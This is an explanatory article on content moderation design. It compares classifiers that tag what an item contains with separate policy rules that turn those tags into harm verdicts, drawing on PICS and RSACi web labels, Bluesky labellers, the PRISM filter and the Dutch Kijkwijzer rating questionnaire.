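# Separating content tags from harm verdicts in safety classification

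## Describing content and judging it as two separate steps

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text, images or video so that a website, an app or an AI system can decide what to show, hide or refuse. Many classifiers directly label an item safe or unsafe. Another design first lists what the item contains, then leaves the judgement to a separate set of rules, which can differ by product, audience or country. Web-labelling schemes and film boards worked this way before machine learning did much of the sorting, and engineers who build moderation systems and AI safeguards have returned to the idea.

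In an invented example, a news agency publishes a photograph of a wounded soldier with a dated caption. He lies at the roadside while two others bandage his leg, and blood has soaked through his trousers onto the ground. Someone whose only job is to describe the picture might record real violence (an actual person hurt, nothing staged or drawn), visible blood, and a news context. Deciding whether anyone should see the picture requires a separate judgment.

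Three products, also invented, now apply their own rules to that record.

| Product | Rule | Outcome for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| General social site | Real violence with visible blood goes behind a warning screen if there is a news context, and comes down if there is none | Warning screen |
| Children's app | No real violence and no blood, whatever the context | Blocked |
| News archive | Real violence is admissible if there is a news context | Shown in full |

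The description is identical in every row. If the picture is reposted with no caption or source, the news tag no longer applies, so the social site removes it and the archive rejects it, while the children's app blocks it as before. If the social site's managers decide that war photographs need no warning, they can rewrite one rule without anyone having to look at the photographs again.

Real policies can look much like these. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy bans videos of dismemberment or exposed organs outside medical contexts and puts some other violent imagery behind a warning screen.

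News agencies have also divided the work in roughly this way. In September 2009 the Associated Press (AP) distributed a photograph of Lance Corporal Joshua Bernard, a 21-year-old US Marine, taken after a rocket-propelled grenade had fatally wounded him in Afghanistan. In its statement, Associated Press (2009) said it had described the image as graphic and sent it to newspapers under embargo to give editors time to decide. Online, the picture appeared only if a site's operators allowed it or a reader clicked to accept it. Editors made different choices. According to ABC News' *Associated Press Photo of Fatally Wounded Marine Stirs Controversy* (2009), a television station in Portland, Maine, kept the picture off the air, the Portland Press Herald ran the story without it, and the Honolulu Star Bulletin printed it. An AP spokesman said that leaving the choice to editors is "how the system is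 designed to work". In its handbook for journalists, Reuters (2008) gives a practical reason for such a system: customers in different markets have different thresholds, and graphic material fit for broadcasters may not suit the agency's own consumer website.

The Bernard case differs from the invented one because his father had asked AP not to distribute the picture, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates telephoned AP's president to press the family's wish. AP went ahead, but said it would mention Gates's call in its note to editors so that they could consider it. A list of what was visible in the picture would not have included the call, which may have mattered more to some editors than the blood. AP also made a judgement before any editor had a say, when it chose to send the picture at all.

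### Tags, verdicts and layers

A *content tag* is a statement that a specified thing is present in an item, such as visible blood or a named drug, with no judgement on whether it is acceptable. Rating bodies call this a content descriptor, and machine-learning papers often call it an attribute or concept. A *harm verdict* is a judgement that an item is harmful, unsuitable or in breach of a rule, such as "too violent for children". A database may store both as labels, and the same kind of model may produce both. The distinction also affects how people label items. In one experiment, they answered differently when asked whether a feature was present than when asked whether the item broke a rule.

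The *detection layer* is the part of a system that assigns tags, whether through a model or a person filling in a form. The tags come from a *taxonomy*, a list of defined categories. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately factual taxonomy of 483 concepts to study safety labels. A tag in it can record that a text mentions a weapon, but not whether the mention is harmful.

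The *policy layer* turns tags into a verdict or an action under a *policy*, the rules in force for one product, audience, country or user. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of language models as moderators, also separates the verdict from the action. In that study, the verdict is whether content violates the policy, and how to respond to a violation, such as by removing the content, is a further choice that depends on context. The social site in the example combined the verdict and the action, since a warning screen is an action.

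Many detection layers return a score instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to set a *threshold*, the score above which the system treats a tag as present or a rule as broken. Changing a tag's threshold can also change the verdict. If an engineer lowers the threshold for blood, the children's app blocks more photographs even though its rules haven't changed.

### Three designs and their notation

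Write $x$ for the item, $y$ for the verdict and $p$ for the policy. A *fixed-verdict classifier* computes

$$y = h(x)$$

The classifier takes an item and returns a verdict. The policy is not an input because training has built it into the model. A classifier trained on the social site's decisions would therefore give the children's app and the archive the social site's verdicts too. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a 2026 paper on image moderation, gives the example of a detector trained only on sexual imagery, which engineers cannot repurpose to find self-harm or political extremism.

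A separated system computes

$$y = f_p(g(x))$$

Here $g$ is the detection layer, which takes the photograph and returns its tags, and $f_p$ is the rule of policy $p$, which takes only the tags and returns a verdict. All policies share the same $g$, but each has its own $f_p$. The nested form $f(g(x))$ comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), in which a model learns to read a knee x-ray for features such as bone spurs and then to grade arthritis from those features alone. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can therefore correct that entry, and the model can regrade the arthritis from the corrected features.

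Oesterling and colleagues applied the same form to safety labels. In one check, they instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label texts once as an annotator who treats weapons as safe and once as an annotator who treats drugs as safe. They then fitted a simple rule $f$ to each set of labels, using the same tags $g$ for both and no other information about the annotators. Neither rule used the tags for the topic its annotator treated as safe.

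A *policy-reading model* computes

$$y = h(x, p)$$

In the one-step approach, a model receives the written policy together with the item and gives a verdict without producing separate tags. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) describe the approach they want to replace this way in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*. In *LPG* (2026), the model receives the content and a numbered list of rules, then returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with the numbers of any rules broken.

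A policy-reading model takes its policy as text, so changing the policy means editing that text. In principle, one such model could serve the social site, the children's app and the archive, as a separated system does, but it doesn't produce the intermediate list of tags. Because it can apply different policies, it is a much stronger alternative to separation than the fixed-verdict classifier, which fails as soon as a second policy is introduced.

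### The claims for and against

The simplest reason for separating the steps is that one description can serve many policies, as AP's package did for hundreds of media clients.

Separating the two steps also allows rules to change without anyone retraining a model. Ahmed and colleagues at Meta write that platforms maintain hundreds of policies, and that with an ordinary one-step classifier each change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system whose operators update policy by editing a library of past cases, without changing the underlying representation models. In the paper's test set of 50,000 notes, 10,000 have labels that change with the policy.

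Supporters also expect decisions to become easier to audit and appeal. If the children's app blocks the soldier's photograph, a user can dispute the tag (it is paint, not blood) or the rule (the app should allow news), and different people may have to answer each complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires something similar. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content must send a statement of reasons, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes both the grounds for the restriction and the facts and circumstances behind it. A policy-reading model can also name the broken rule, but tags add a record of the facts.

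However, tags may not be neutral in the first place. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news, publishes a list of warning tags called *Content Warning* that mixes two kinds of definition. The definition of fantasy violence is a description, content that "contains violent actions of a fantasy nature", but the definition of plain violence is partly a verdict, because it covers content that "could be perceived as offensive" due to the violence. The invented example has a similar problem, since whoever assigns "news context" has to decide what counts as news.

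Critics also doubt that a harm judgement can be broken down into small facts. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) catalogues the complications in platform policies, which include exceptions, review conditions, rules that override other rules and rules that shift another rule's boundary. In a first measurement by Oesterling and colleagues, on texts about drugs and weapons, simple rules over tags matched between 71% and 91% of the verdicts given by five language models and by the dataset's human labellers. These figures somewhat overstate how well the rules worked, because for one of the models the rules caught only 47% of the texts it had labelled unsafe. An automatic text-matching step had assigned the tags, though, so the misses may come from poor tagging rather than from judgements that can't be broken down. Any two of the models also disagreed with each other on 10% to 20% of the texts.

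The last objection is that information is lost between the steps. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised it early, and according to *Concept frustration* (2026), accuracy may fall below that of a one-step model when the answer depends strongly on concepts missing from the list. The size of the loss varies with the task. Koh and colleagues found that naming the features first did not make predictions worse on the knee x-rays. When they had to tell 200 bird species apart by 112 features, the error rate rose from 17.5% for a one-step model to 24% for a model whose two steps they had trained independently. Training the steps together reduced it to 19.9%, but joint training also lets the features shift to suit the final answer, so they describe the content less neutrally.

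Ahmed and colleagues found the same tension with misleading advertisements. In their system, a describing model passes written summaries, rather than tags, to a judging model. Without training, this did about as well as a single step, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 64.9% against 64.1% on legitimate advertisements. After three rounds of training, in which the describing model earned a reward whenever its summary led to the correct verdict, the score rose to 79.3%, compared with 75.3% for a one-step classifier trained in the standard way. The separated system therefore scored clearly higher only after its descriptions had adapted to the verdict. They tested only one moderation task, so it is unclear whether summaries adapted this way would also work for a different policy.

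### What each case can test

Ten cases bear on these claims, and they supply different kinds of evidence. Several are records of systems that people have used. PICS and RSACi, labelling schemes for the early web, and the labels on the social network Bluesky let readers set their own filters, so their history tests whether one description can serve many policies. Film and game ratings computed from content questionnaires show how far explicit rules can produce judgements that parents will rely on. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, is a harder test of reusing one description, because the policies in its case are the criminal laws of many countries. Commercial moderation services that return a score for each category provide evidence about thresholds and about how descriptive their categories are.

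Other cases provide measurements. The experiment on facts and rule violations uses human labellers to test whether one kind of label can replace the other. Abuse classifiers built from smaller questions show how breaking a judgement into parts affects accuracy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats an image's acceptability as dependent on both the image and the policy in force, and its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, measures whether models change their verdict when only the policy changes. Guard models that read a written policy allow a comparison with the one-step approach.

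Biology safeguards on AI systems check a request's topic first and then its danger. They provide evidence from a field where missing a dangerous request could do grave harm and refusing a harmless one hinders ordinary science. The cases of book ratings in Texas and the games marketplace itch.io concern what happens after tagging, when an outside party, such as a state or payment company, acts on tags that someone else assigned.

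## Web labels with filters set by the reader in PICS, RSACi and Bluesky

In 1995 legislators in several countries, including the United States, proposed restricting what people could put on the internet, often to protect children. Software companies and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, responded with the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). A page's author or an outside organisation labelled the page, and a program on the reader's side compared the label with limits a parent had chosen, so nobody had to take the page down. Resnick and Miller (1996), in *PICS*, argued that appropriateness depends on who is supervising, who is reading and where. What suits one fifteen-year-old may not suit another, and a game that is fine at home may be out of place at school. The labeller doesn't know these circumstances, so PICS left the decision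 to the reader's side.

### From vocabulary to filter

In PICS, an organisation called a rating service published its vocabulary in a machine-readable file. The file listed the categories, the values each could take, and a short text or icon for every value. Resnick and Miller's example encodes the American film ratings as a single category with values from 0 for G to 4 for NC-17. PICS prescribed no categories, so a service could rate pages for violence or, as Resnick and Miller suggest Yahoo might, for "coolness".

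Authors could then label their own pages in that vocabulary, and third parties could label a page without its owner's consent, as the Simon Wiesenthal Center might do with neo-Nazi sites. A label contained the addresses of the rating service and the page, the issue and expiry dates, and the ratings. It could be in the page's HTML, come with the page from the web server, or come from a separate server called a label bureau.

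The last part was the selection software, which read the ratings and applied the parent's settings. A sample label in the article ends with the ratings "l 3 s 2 v 0". The letters stand for language, sex and violence, and the numbers are levels. On the scales of RSACi, the leading vocabulary of the time, these ratings mean the page contains strong or vulgar language and clothed sexual touching, and no violence beyond harmless conflict. Given this label, the software lets the page through if the parent permits language up to 3 and sex up to 2, and blocks it if the parent permits language only up to 2.

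In the notation introduced earlier, the detection layer $g$ returns a list of ratings $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and a parent's policy is a list of limits $t_1, \dots, t_k$. The filter blocks the page if

$$r_i > t_i \quad \text{for at least one category } i$$

With four categories and a limit from 0 to 4 for each, a parent can choose among $5^4 = 625$ policies without anyone relabelling a page. But each limit applies regardless of the page's ratings in the other categories, so a parent cannot allow nudity in a museum's catalogue while blocking it elsewhere.

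PICS also divided the work into more than two parts. In *PICS, Censorship, & Intellectual Freedom FAQ*, Resnick (1999) lists six jobs that different parties could do: choosing the vocabulary, assigning labels, distributing them, writing the filter software, setting the filter's criteria, and installing it. For example, a church group could publish recommended settings without labelling any pages or writing any code, and a parent could adopt them with one click.

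### How neutral were the RSACi scales?

The software industry set up the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC) in 1994 in response to US senators who were threatening to legislate on violent computer games. In April 1996 RSAC adapted its game ratings for websites under the name RSACi. A site's owner filled in an online questionnaire, received a level from 0 to 4 for each of violence, nudity, sex and language, and pasted the resulting label into the site's code. Microsoft built the scales into Internet Explorer 3, with a slider for each category.

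Martin's *An Alternative to Government Regulation and Censorship* uses two pairs of terms to distinguish RSACi from film ratings. The first pair comes from Joel Federman's work on media ratings. A *descriptive* rating reports what the content is, often under several headings. An *evaluative* rating judges the content by a standard of harmfulness and typically gives one indicator, such as a minimum age. The second pair, from Reagle and colleagues, distinguishes a *deterministic* process, which derives the rating from an objective method, from a *nondeterministic* one, which relies on the opinions of a rating body.

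Hollywood's ratings are evaluative and nondeterministic, since a board watches the film and decides which ages may see it. RSACi aimed to be descriptive and deterministic. A system can also be both deterministic and evaluative, such as a questionnaire that computes an age rating. Martin accepts that no real system is purely descriptive or purely deterministic, and the RSACi levels, slightly shortened here, show this.

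| Level | Violence | Nudity | Sex | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless conflict, some damage to objects | None, and no revealing attire | Romance without sex | Inoffensive slang |
| 1 | Creatures hurt or killed, fighting | Revealing attire | Passionate kissing | Mild expletives |
| 2 | Humans hurt or killed, a little blood | Partial nudity | Clothed sexual touching | Expletives, non-sexual anatomical terms |
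| 3 | Humans hurt or killed, blood and gore | Non-sexual frontal nudity | Non-explicit sexual activity | Strong, vulgar or hate language, obscene gestures |
| 4 | Wanton and gratuitous violence, torture, rape | Provocative frontal nudity | Explicit sexual activity, sex crimes | Crude sexual references, extreme hate language |

Much of RSACi describes content. Two parents who disagree about whether a child should see blood can still agree that there is blood in the picture. But the top violence level uses the word "gratuitous", which means that nothing in the story or report warrants the violence. To apply it, a rater must decide whether the violence was justified, and that decision was supposed to be the parent's. The nudity scale has the same problem between levels 3 and 4, where the same body can get either rating depending on whether the rater finds the pose provocative.

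The numbering also reflects value judgments, even where the wording is plain. Killing an animal is level 1, and injuring a person with a little blood is level 2. A parent who objects more to killing animals than to minor injuries to people cannot set the filter to match, because any limit that blocks level 1 also blocks level 2. Hate language starts at the same level as ordinary vulgarity, so anyone who allows strong swearing must also allow some hate language. RSAC could have recorded these facts separately, but the scale combined them according to its view of which content is worse.

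RSAC could reply that owners never applied the bare words, since they answered specific questions under detailed guidelines. For example, Lasica (1997) reports in *X-Rated Ratings?* that calling a police officer a "pig" counted as an epithet and put a page at level 3 for language. A guideline like that helps two raters agree because RSAC has made the judgement for them, and a deterministic process can repeat a judgement as reliably as it can report a fact.

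### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call the ideas behind words such as "cruel", "rude" and "brutal" *thick concepts*, because they seem to combine description with evaluation. "Gratuitous" is plausibly another such word. "Wrong" and "good" are thin by comparison, because calling an act wrong gives almost no information about what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the term comes from Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described such concepts as both guided by the world and action-guiding. Whether "cruel" applies depends on what someone did, and if it applies, that often gives someone a reason to act.

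Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "cruel" can be separated from the disapproval, and the answer matters to anyone designing tags. R. M. Hare held that one could replace "cruel" with a neutral description of the conduct plus an expression of disapproval. If he was right, RSACi's designers could have fixed their top level by tagging torture, rape and whatever else they had in mind, and leaving the disapproval to parents.

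Hilary Putnam thought it hopeless to separate description from evaluation in a word like "cruel", because, as the Mises Review quotes him, nobody can give its descriptive meaning without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Cruel" can't just mean "causing great pain", since surgeons did that before anaesthetics without being cruel, and each attempt to fix the definition seems to need another word of the same sort. On another view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, "brutal" is related to "bad" as "red" is to "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but it isn't colour plus some further ingredient, and brutality may likewise be a way of being bad that can't be split into badness and a neutral description. If that is right, some categories that parents care about have no exact equivalent in neutral tags.

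Tags that carry a value judgement can still be useful to people who reject the values behind them. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so a judgement follows from a description. Critics reply, using the word "lewd", that a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it. That person might still predict fairly well what others would call lewd, and so could label pages with the word, or read such labels, without sharing the attitude. This works as long as people apply the word to the same things, but where they don't, readers learn mostly about the rater from the label.

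Values also enter through the choice of categories. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which took over from RSAC around 2000, replaced the sliding scales with yes-or-no statements, such as whether a site showed bare breasts or contained gambling. It first advertised these as neutral and objective. Archer, who had worked at ICRA for eight years, reports in *ICRAfail* (2009) that it dropped the phrase because critics kept objecting to it. Listing offensive language or the promotion of weapons marks them as things to worry about, and leaving a subject out is also a choice. The statements were still open to argument. Archer asks how skimpy a swimsuit has to be before it counts as bare buttocks, and whether a national lottery is gambling.

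### Weinberg's dilemma

Jonathan Weinberg, a law professor at Wayne State University, argued that even if a designer avoided every loaded word, the labels would fail in another way. *Rating the Net* (Weinberg, 1997) borrows a distinction between rules and standards from legal theory. A rule depends on a few easily checked facts, such as whether a photograph shows exposed genitals, while a standard requires judgement, such as whether a site suits a child under 13. Standards work when the people applying them share a culture. Yahoo, which then sorted websites by hand, kept its directory consistent by having the same 20 people classify everything in one building, where they argued constantly about what belonged where.

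A system that covers much of the web needs too many raters to rely on a shared outlook. RSACi planned for site owners to rate their own sites, and they could be consistent only by following rules. But many parents want distinctions based on standards, which require judgment. They would like to block pornography and allow a sex-education page or a painting, and no simple checkable fact separates these. RSACi therefore didn't try to draw that distinction. SafeSurf, a rival scheme, asked site owners whether the nudity on their sites was "artistic", "erotic" or "pornographic". Weinberg thought this gave SafeSurf better categories but inconsistent answers.

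Jonathan Wallace wrote "An Auschwitz Alphabet", an online work about the Holocaust that describes violence done to prisoners' sexual organs. He refused to rate his site because he feared that a self-rating system would make him either declare the work suitable for all ages or class it with pornography.

Martin concedes the difficulty. Michelangelo's David rates 3 for nudity on the RSACi scale, like any other frontal nude. Adding tags for art, education and news would help, but each context would need its own limits. A parent with separate settings for ordinary pages, educational or artistic pages, and news would have to choose twelve numbers instead of four. The context tags would also be standards, so they would have the same inconsistency.

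Part of this argument is outdated because wide coverage no longer requires many human raters. A single trained model can now apply one standard to every page, which removes much of the disagreement between raters. Weinberg's other worry, about "hidden value choices", remains, because the model's standard for what is artistic reflects choices that a parent setting a filter cannot see.

Weinberg's second objection was that a filter must either admit or block pages with no label. Admitting them lets through most of what a parent wants to avoid, while blocking them limits the child to sites whose owners had a commercial reason to fill in the form, and excludes the student's home page and the amateur archive. Weinberg called this a flattening of speech. He also didn't think American law could compel everyone to label. The Supreme Court had struck down rules forcing speakers to make even factual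 statements they would rather omit, and he argued that a rating isn't purely factual because it commits the speaker to somebody else's categories.

In his FAQ, Resnick answers Weinberg by name and calls the flattening a serious concern, but he considers it inherent in any medium, because people avoid the unknown when there is a risk and information about popular things is always easier to find. He answers the complaint about lost nuance by arguing that people who make many quick decisions must rely on partial information, so society should decide which choices deserve a full discussion and leave the rest to labels. The first reply is weaker than the second, because someone browsing without a filter may skip an unfamiliar page but can also open it and find that it is harmless, which is impossible with a filter that blocks everything unlabelled.

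### News sites and the fear of censorship

News was especially hard to rate with RSACi. MSNBC began rating its website in late 1996, but its editors had to review every story, and readers complained when reports of bombings and murders were rated 0 for violence. MSNBC stopped rating its site in March 1997. Because browsers with filters turned on could block unrated sites, a coalition of publishers proposed a fifth label, "RSAC News", which news sites would carry instead of rating their stories. Readers could switch the label on or off.

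The plan failed because of disputes over who would qualify. Lasica reports that RSAC's director wanted to give the label to "legitimate, objective news" and refuse it to magazines of opinion such as Salon and Slate. Time Inc. rejected any standard for labelling news, and other critics said the coalition was setting up a licensing system for journalists. On 28 August 1997, representatives of about 25 news organisations voted almost unanimously to drop the label and oppose ratings for news sites. By the next day, the Wall Street Journal had removed the ratings from its own site. The invented rules for the soldier's photograph relied on a "news context" tag, but news organisations could not agree on what such a tag meant or whom they would trust to assign it.

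Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, pointed out that a company, an internet provider or a national government could run a PICS filter just as a parent could, and that the user might never know. When W3C proposed PICSRules, a standard format for filter settings, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a civil-liberties group, urged W3C to reject it, according to Computerworld's *Anti-censorship group Asks W3C to reject PICS addition*. The campaign expected repressive governments to use the format.

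The FAQ mainly defends PICS by arguing that labelling and filtering are separate acts, and that centralised filtering deserves much of the bad reputation labels have. It then considers what a government might do. A state with its own list of banned addresses gains almost nothing from PICS, since it can block those addresses directly. PICS makes it somewhat easier to force publishers to label their own material, because the labels now work with existing filters. It also makes it practical to require filtering based on labels from non-government sources, which would otherwise have been difficult. Resnick expects easier controls to lead to more controls overall, but also expects some of the new individual controls to replace central ones.

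That answer is a candid concession of much of Lessig's case. The design's appeal is that anyone can apply a policy to a published description, but that includes censors and, as in the recent delisting of games on itch.io, payment companies.

### How PICS and ICRA ended

Few sites had labels for parents or censors to use. Lasica wrote that by October 1997 about 43,000 sites, out of more than a million, had rated themselves with RSACi. ICRA did no better, despite European Union money and a vocabulary that Archer still considers its best work. He doubts that the number of sites carrying an ICRA label ever reached 10,000, because most people who generated a label never put it on their site, and many of those who did soon took it off. Most of ICRA's member companies never labelled their sites. With so few labels, filters were useless if they allowed unlabelled sites and blocked most of the web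 if they didn't.

The policy side failed as well. ICRA's vocabulary had grown to 46 terms, far too many for a parent to go through, so trusted organisations were supposed to publish ready-made settings. Almost none did. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, produced one set, and an academic made another that blocked only portrayals of smoking. National film boards refused because they would be blamed for every bad page their settings let through, including pages that somebody else had labelled wrongly. Separating description from judgement had split the responsibility, and well-known organisations did not want to answer for verdicts based on other people's tags.

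Makers of filters readily adopted a much cruder label devised by the American adult industry. The tag means only "Restricted to Adults" and is identical on every page that carries it. In Federman's terms, it is evaluative. When nearly everyone wants the same policy, such as keeping pornography from children, a ready-made verdict takes less effort than a description and works about as well.

ICRA stopped operating in 2008. The following year, W3C's *PICS Superseded by POWDER* (2009) announced a successor to PICS, the Protocol for Web Description Resources (POWDER), which could describe groups of pages more flexibly, and W3C closed the PICS interest group. POWDER did not revive label-based filtering. When a webmaster asked in 2011 which PICS labels to use, Archer (2011) replied that there was no advantage in adding any, because the filters people used worked well without them. In *Why simple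 content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, Archer (2025) warned engineers discussing online age restrictions that a system that relies only on voluntary labels from authors will fail as ICRA did.

This history is weaker evidence against separating tags from verdicts than it looks. Modern filters assign categories themselves instead of relying on authors, and too few pages ever had RSACi or ICRA labels to show whether one description could serve many households. The history does show that a flexible policy layer needs someone willing to write the policies. Archer came to think that only a handful of parents would have used the filters, even if every site had been labelled and good settings had been available.

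### Labellers on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky revived the idea in 2024. It runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules that lets other people run compatible apps and servers. A *labeller* is a service that attaches labels to posts, accounts, lists or feeds. Anyone can run one, and both Bluesky's moderation team and volunteers do. White, in *Thoughts tagged "content moderation"*, mentions labellers that mark phobia triggers, spoilers, AI-generated images and posts about beans. White also runs one for cryptocurrency spam. Users can label their own posts, but only from a short list fixed by the protocol.

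A Bluesky label is much like a PICS label, with the issuer, the address of the post, the time of issue, an optional expiry date and a value such as "spider". It differs in how the labeller defines that value. According to AT Protocol's current documentation, *Labels*, the definition sets whether the app covers the whole post, only its images or nothing, whether any notice appears as an alarm or as neutral information, and whether the default is to hide, warn or ignore. The sample "Spider Warning" in AT Protocol's *Creating a Labeler* covers the images, raises an alert and defaults to a warning. Subscribers can change that default to any of the three settings. They have less choice, or none, over other labels and removals.

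| What affects the post | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a service the user has chosen | Spider warning | Set it to hide, warn or ignore |
| Adult-content label | Pornography, graphic violence | Adjust it only after enabling adult content; until then the post stays hidden |
| Fixed warning | The label "!warn" | Click past it, but not switch it off |
| Fixed hiding | The label "!hide" | Nothing |
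| Network takedown | Illegal material | Nothing, because the servers no longer supply the post |

Users cannot unsubscribe from Bluesky's in-house moderation inside its own app. Bluesky says that users who disagree with it can keep their contacts and move to another app on the same network that has its own moderation. Switching apps does not give access to material blocked on the servers, such as child sexual abuse images. The company planned it this way from the start. Its 2023 outline, *Composable Moderation*, puts the removal of illegal content first and applies the user's choices to what is left.

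Bluesky puts a default into each label definition, which moves part of the policy layer into the labels. This deals with the problem that made ICRA's ready-made settings fail, because whoever writes the labels also supplies a usable policy, and a subscriber who changes nothing still gets a working filter. Bluesky also deals with missing labels, since labellers rather than authors label the posts, and unlabelled posts still appear.

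Bluesky's labelling system sacrifices neutrality. The label "!hide" gives a verdict on a post without describing it. Bluesky's own examples of possible labels include "Satire" and "Politics", which are roughly descriptive, but also "Dislike", which reports an attitude, and "Rude", the word Foot and her critics argued over. The system handles all these labels alike, so a reader who wants only descriptions has to pick labellers who supply them.

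Labels do get reused under other people's rules, as PICS was designed to allow. Blacksky, which has its own web app, runs a separate moderation service aimed at reducing the harm that Black users experience on Bluesky. Blacksky's feed automatically drops every post that Bluesky's AI-based labeller has marked, regardless of which label it applied.

### Filters that learn the reader's limits

Both PICS and Bluesky expect people to choose settings, and Archer's experience suggests that few will. Researchers have recently tried to infer the settings instead. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a filter for hateful text that keeps a separate threshold for each user on ten dimensions, including insult, violence and dehumanisation. Language models acting as a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist score each post, and another model combines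 their scores into a decision for that user. Accuracy rose by up to 32% over versions that treated everyone alike.

New users start from the population's median thresholds. When a user flags a post whose severity score $s$ on some dimension lies below the current threshold $t$, the system lowers the threshold:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha s$$

The step size $\alpha$ starts near 0.3 and shrinks to 0.1 after 100 rated items, so early feedback counts for more. If a new user with a violence threshold of 0.6 flags a post with a violence score of 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.51, compared with 0.57 for an experienced user. Posts that a user sees but does not flag can raise the threshold if they score well above it.

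However, users don't give a reason when they flag a post, and the published procedure updates all ten dimensions at once. Suppose a new user with every threshold at 0.6 flags a post that scores 0.9 for insult and 0 for violence. The insult threshold stays at 0.6 because the post already exceeded it, but the violence threshold falls to 0.42, which makes the filter stricter about something the user didn't complain about. With RSACi, a parent could choose which slider to move.

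PRISM also does not use one description of a post for all readers. Before a model scores a post, the system gives it information about the user, such as an extremely low tolerance for dehumanising language. In the earlier notation, the tags come from $g(x, p)$ instead of $g(x)$ because they depend on the reader's policy as well as the post. Scores made for one reader therefore cannot safely be reused for another.

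## Film and game ratings computed from content questionnaires

In the Dutch rating system Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), someone at the broadcaster or film distributor answers questions about a production, and a computer program works out a minimum age from the answers. Every household sees the same age, so parents don't have to choose settings as they did with ICRA's filters. The Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM), which the audiovisual industry founded in 1999, introduced the system in 2001. In the terms Martin applied to RSACi, Kijkwijzer is deterministic but evaluative, because a fixed method produces a verdict about harm.

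The people who answer the questions are *coders*, employees whom NICAM has trained. According to Kijkwijzer's explanation for coders, they watch the production and answer sixty questions online about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drug and alcohol abuse, and coarse language. The program gives each subject an age, and the highest age becomes the rating. If $q$ stands for the coder's answers and $a_i(q)$ for the age that the rules attach to subject $i$, the rating is

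$$R = \max_i a_i(q)$$

Viewers also see a pictogram for the subject that produced the rating, or up to three if several subjects tie. A film that reaches 12 for both violence and fear, and lower for everything else, gets a 12 with both pictograms. The coders who watch the film never propose an age, and a program computes the rating from their answers alone.

### One imaginary film, from answers to rating

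Version 1.2 of the coding form (NICAM, April 2004) is detailed enough to try out on an invented crime drama. In a brief scene filmed from a distance, two cocaine dealers punch a rival in a city car park. He later appears with a broken nose. His young daughter sees the attack and runs away screaming, and her mother doesn't find her until the last scene. The characters swear, and between the attack and the last scene the dealers take cocaine at parties where everybody has a good time and nobody is harmed.

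| Subject | Main answers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Hand-to-hand violence, of a kind people could really carry out; not "intrusive"; no serious injury | The camera keeps its distance and nothing accentuates the man's pain; the form lists a broken nose as not serious |
| Fear | An extremely frightened person; no immediate rescue; an everyday setting | A rescue at the end of the film doesn't count as immediate, and a city counts as everyday |
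| Sex and discrimination | None | Nothing of the kind occurs |
| Drugs and alcohol | Hard drugs, shown in a favourable light, with no explicit warning | The parties look like fun and have no bad consequences |
| Bad language | Present | The characters swear |

The form contains no ages, because the program adds them afterwards. Kijkwijzer's later guide to the pictograms lists hard drugs shown favourably under 16. Suppose a film shows cocaine favourably, and its answers on violence and fear each lead to a 12 rating, while those on swearing lead to a lower one. The film is rated 16 and carries only the drugs pictogram. If the distributor cuts the cocaine, the rating drops to 12 and the film carries pictograms for violence and fear.

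Because the rating is the highest of the six subject ages, a film that reaches 12 on five subjects is still rated 12, although some parents might find it harder to watch than a film that reaches 16 on one. But anyone who knows the age for each subject can see which subject decided the rating and what would have to change to lower it.

Whether the film is rated 12 or 16 here depends on one answer about whether it shows cocaine favourably. NICAM defines this narrowly, as situations that clearly express the view that drug use is good and has only positive effects. If one guest wakes up ill after a party, a careful coder might answer no. The answer is still an interpretation of the film, even though the coder doesn't assign the age rating.

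### Questions chosen by a theory of harm

Valkenburg and colleagues (2002, *Kijkwijzer*) designed the system using research about children and the media and a survey of Dutch parents. Most parents wanted to know about the content of productions, particularly the six subjects that the questionnaire covers, and they also wanted age ratings. According to Kijkwijzer's guide to the pictograms, the system takes into account that watching violence can make children more aggressive, blunt their reaction to violence, or frighten them.

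These effects explain why the questionnaire includes questions that would seem odd in a simple list of what is on screen. Coders must decide whether people could in principle carry out the violent acts shown. The karate fights in *Power Rangers* count as feasible and the laser fights in *Star Wars* do not, which makes sense if the worry is that children will copy what they watch. A separate question covers violence against criminals by good characters, whom a child may be more willing to imitate than the villains. The questions about fear cover whether the frightening events happen in a place like the child's own school or street, or in an unusual setting such as a pirate ship or a costume drama.

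Questions about injuries appear under both violence and fear. The violence questions cover injuries caused by visible violence, while the fear questions cover injuries in general but count serious injuries only when they happen to people. One wound can therefore count towards both subjects, for different reasons.

Each answer may be a fair description, but NICAM chose which descriptions to collect based on its idea of harm. This limits who else can use the answers. The academic whose ICRA settings blocked only portrayals of smoking could not use a Kijkwijzer record from 2004, because the form had no question about smoking.

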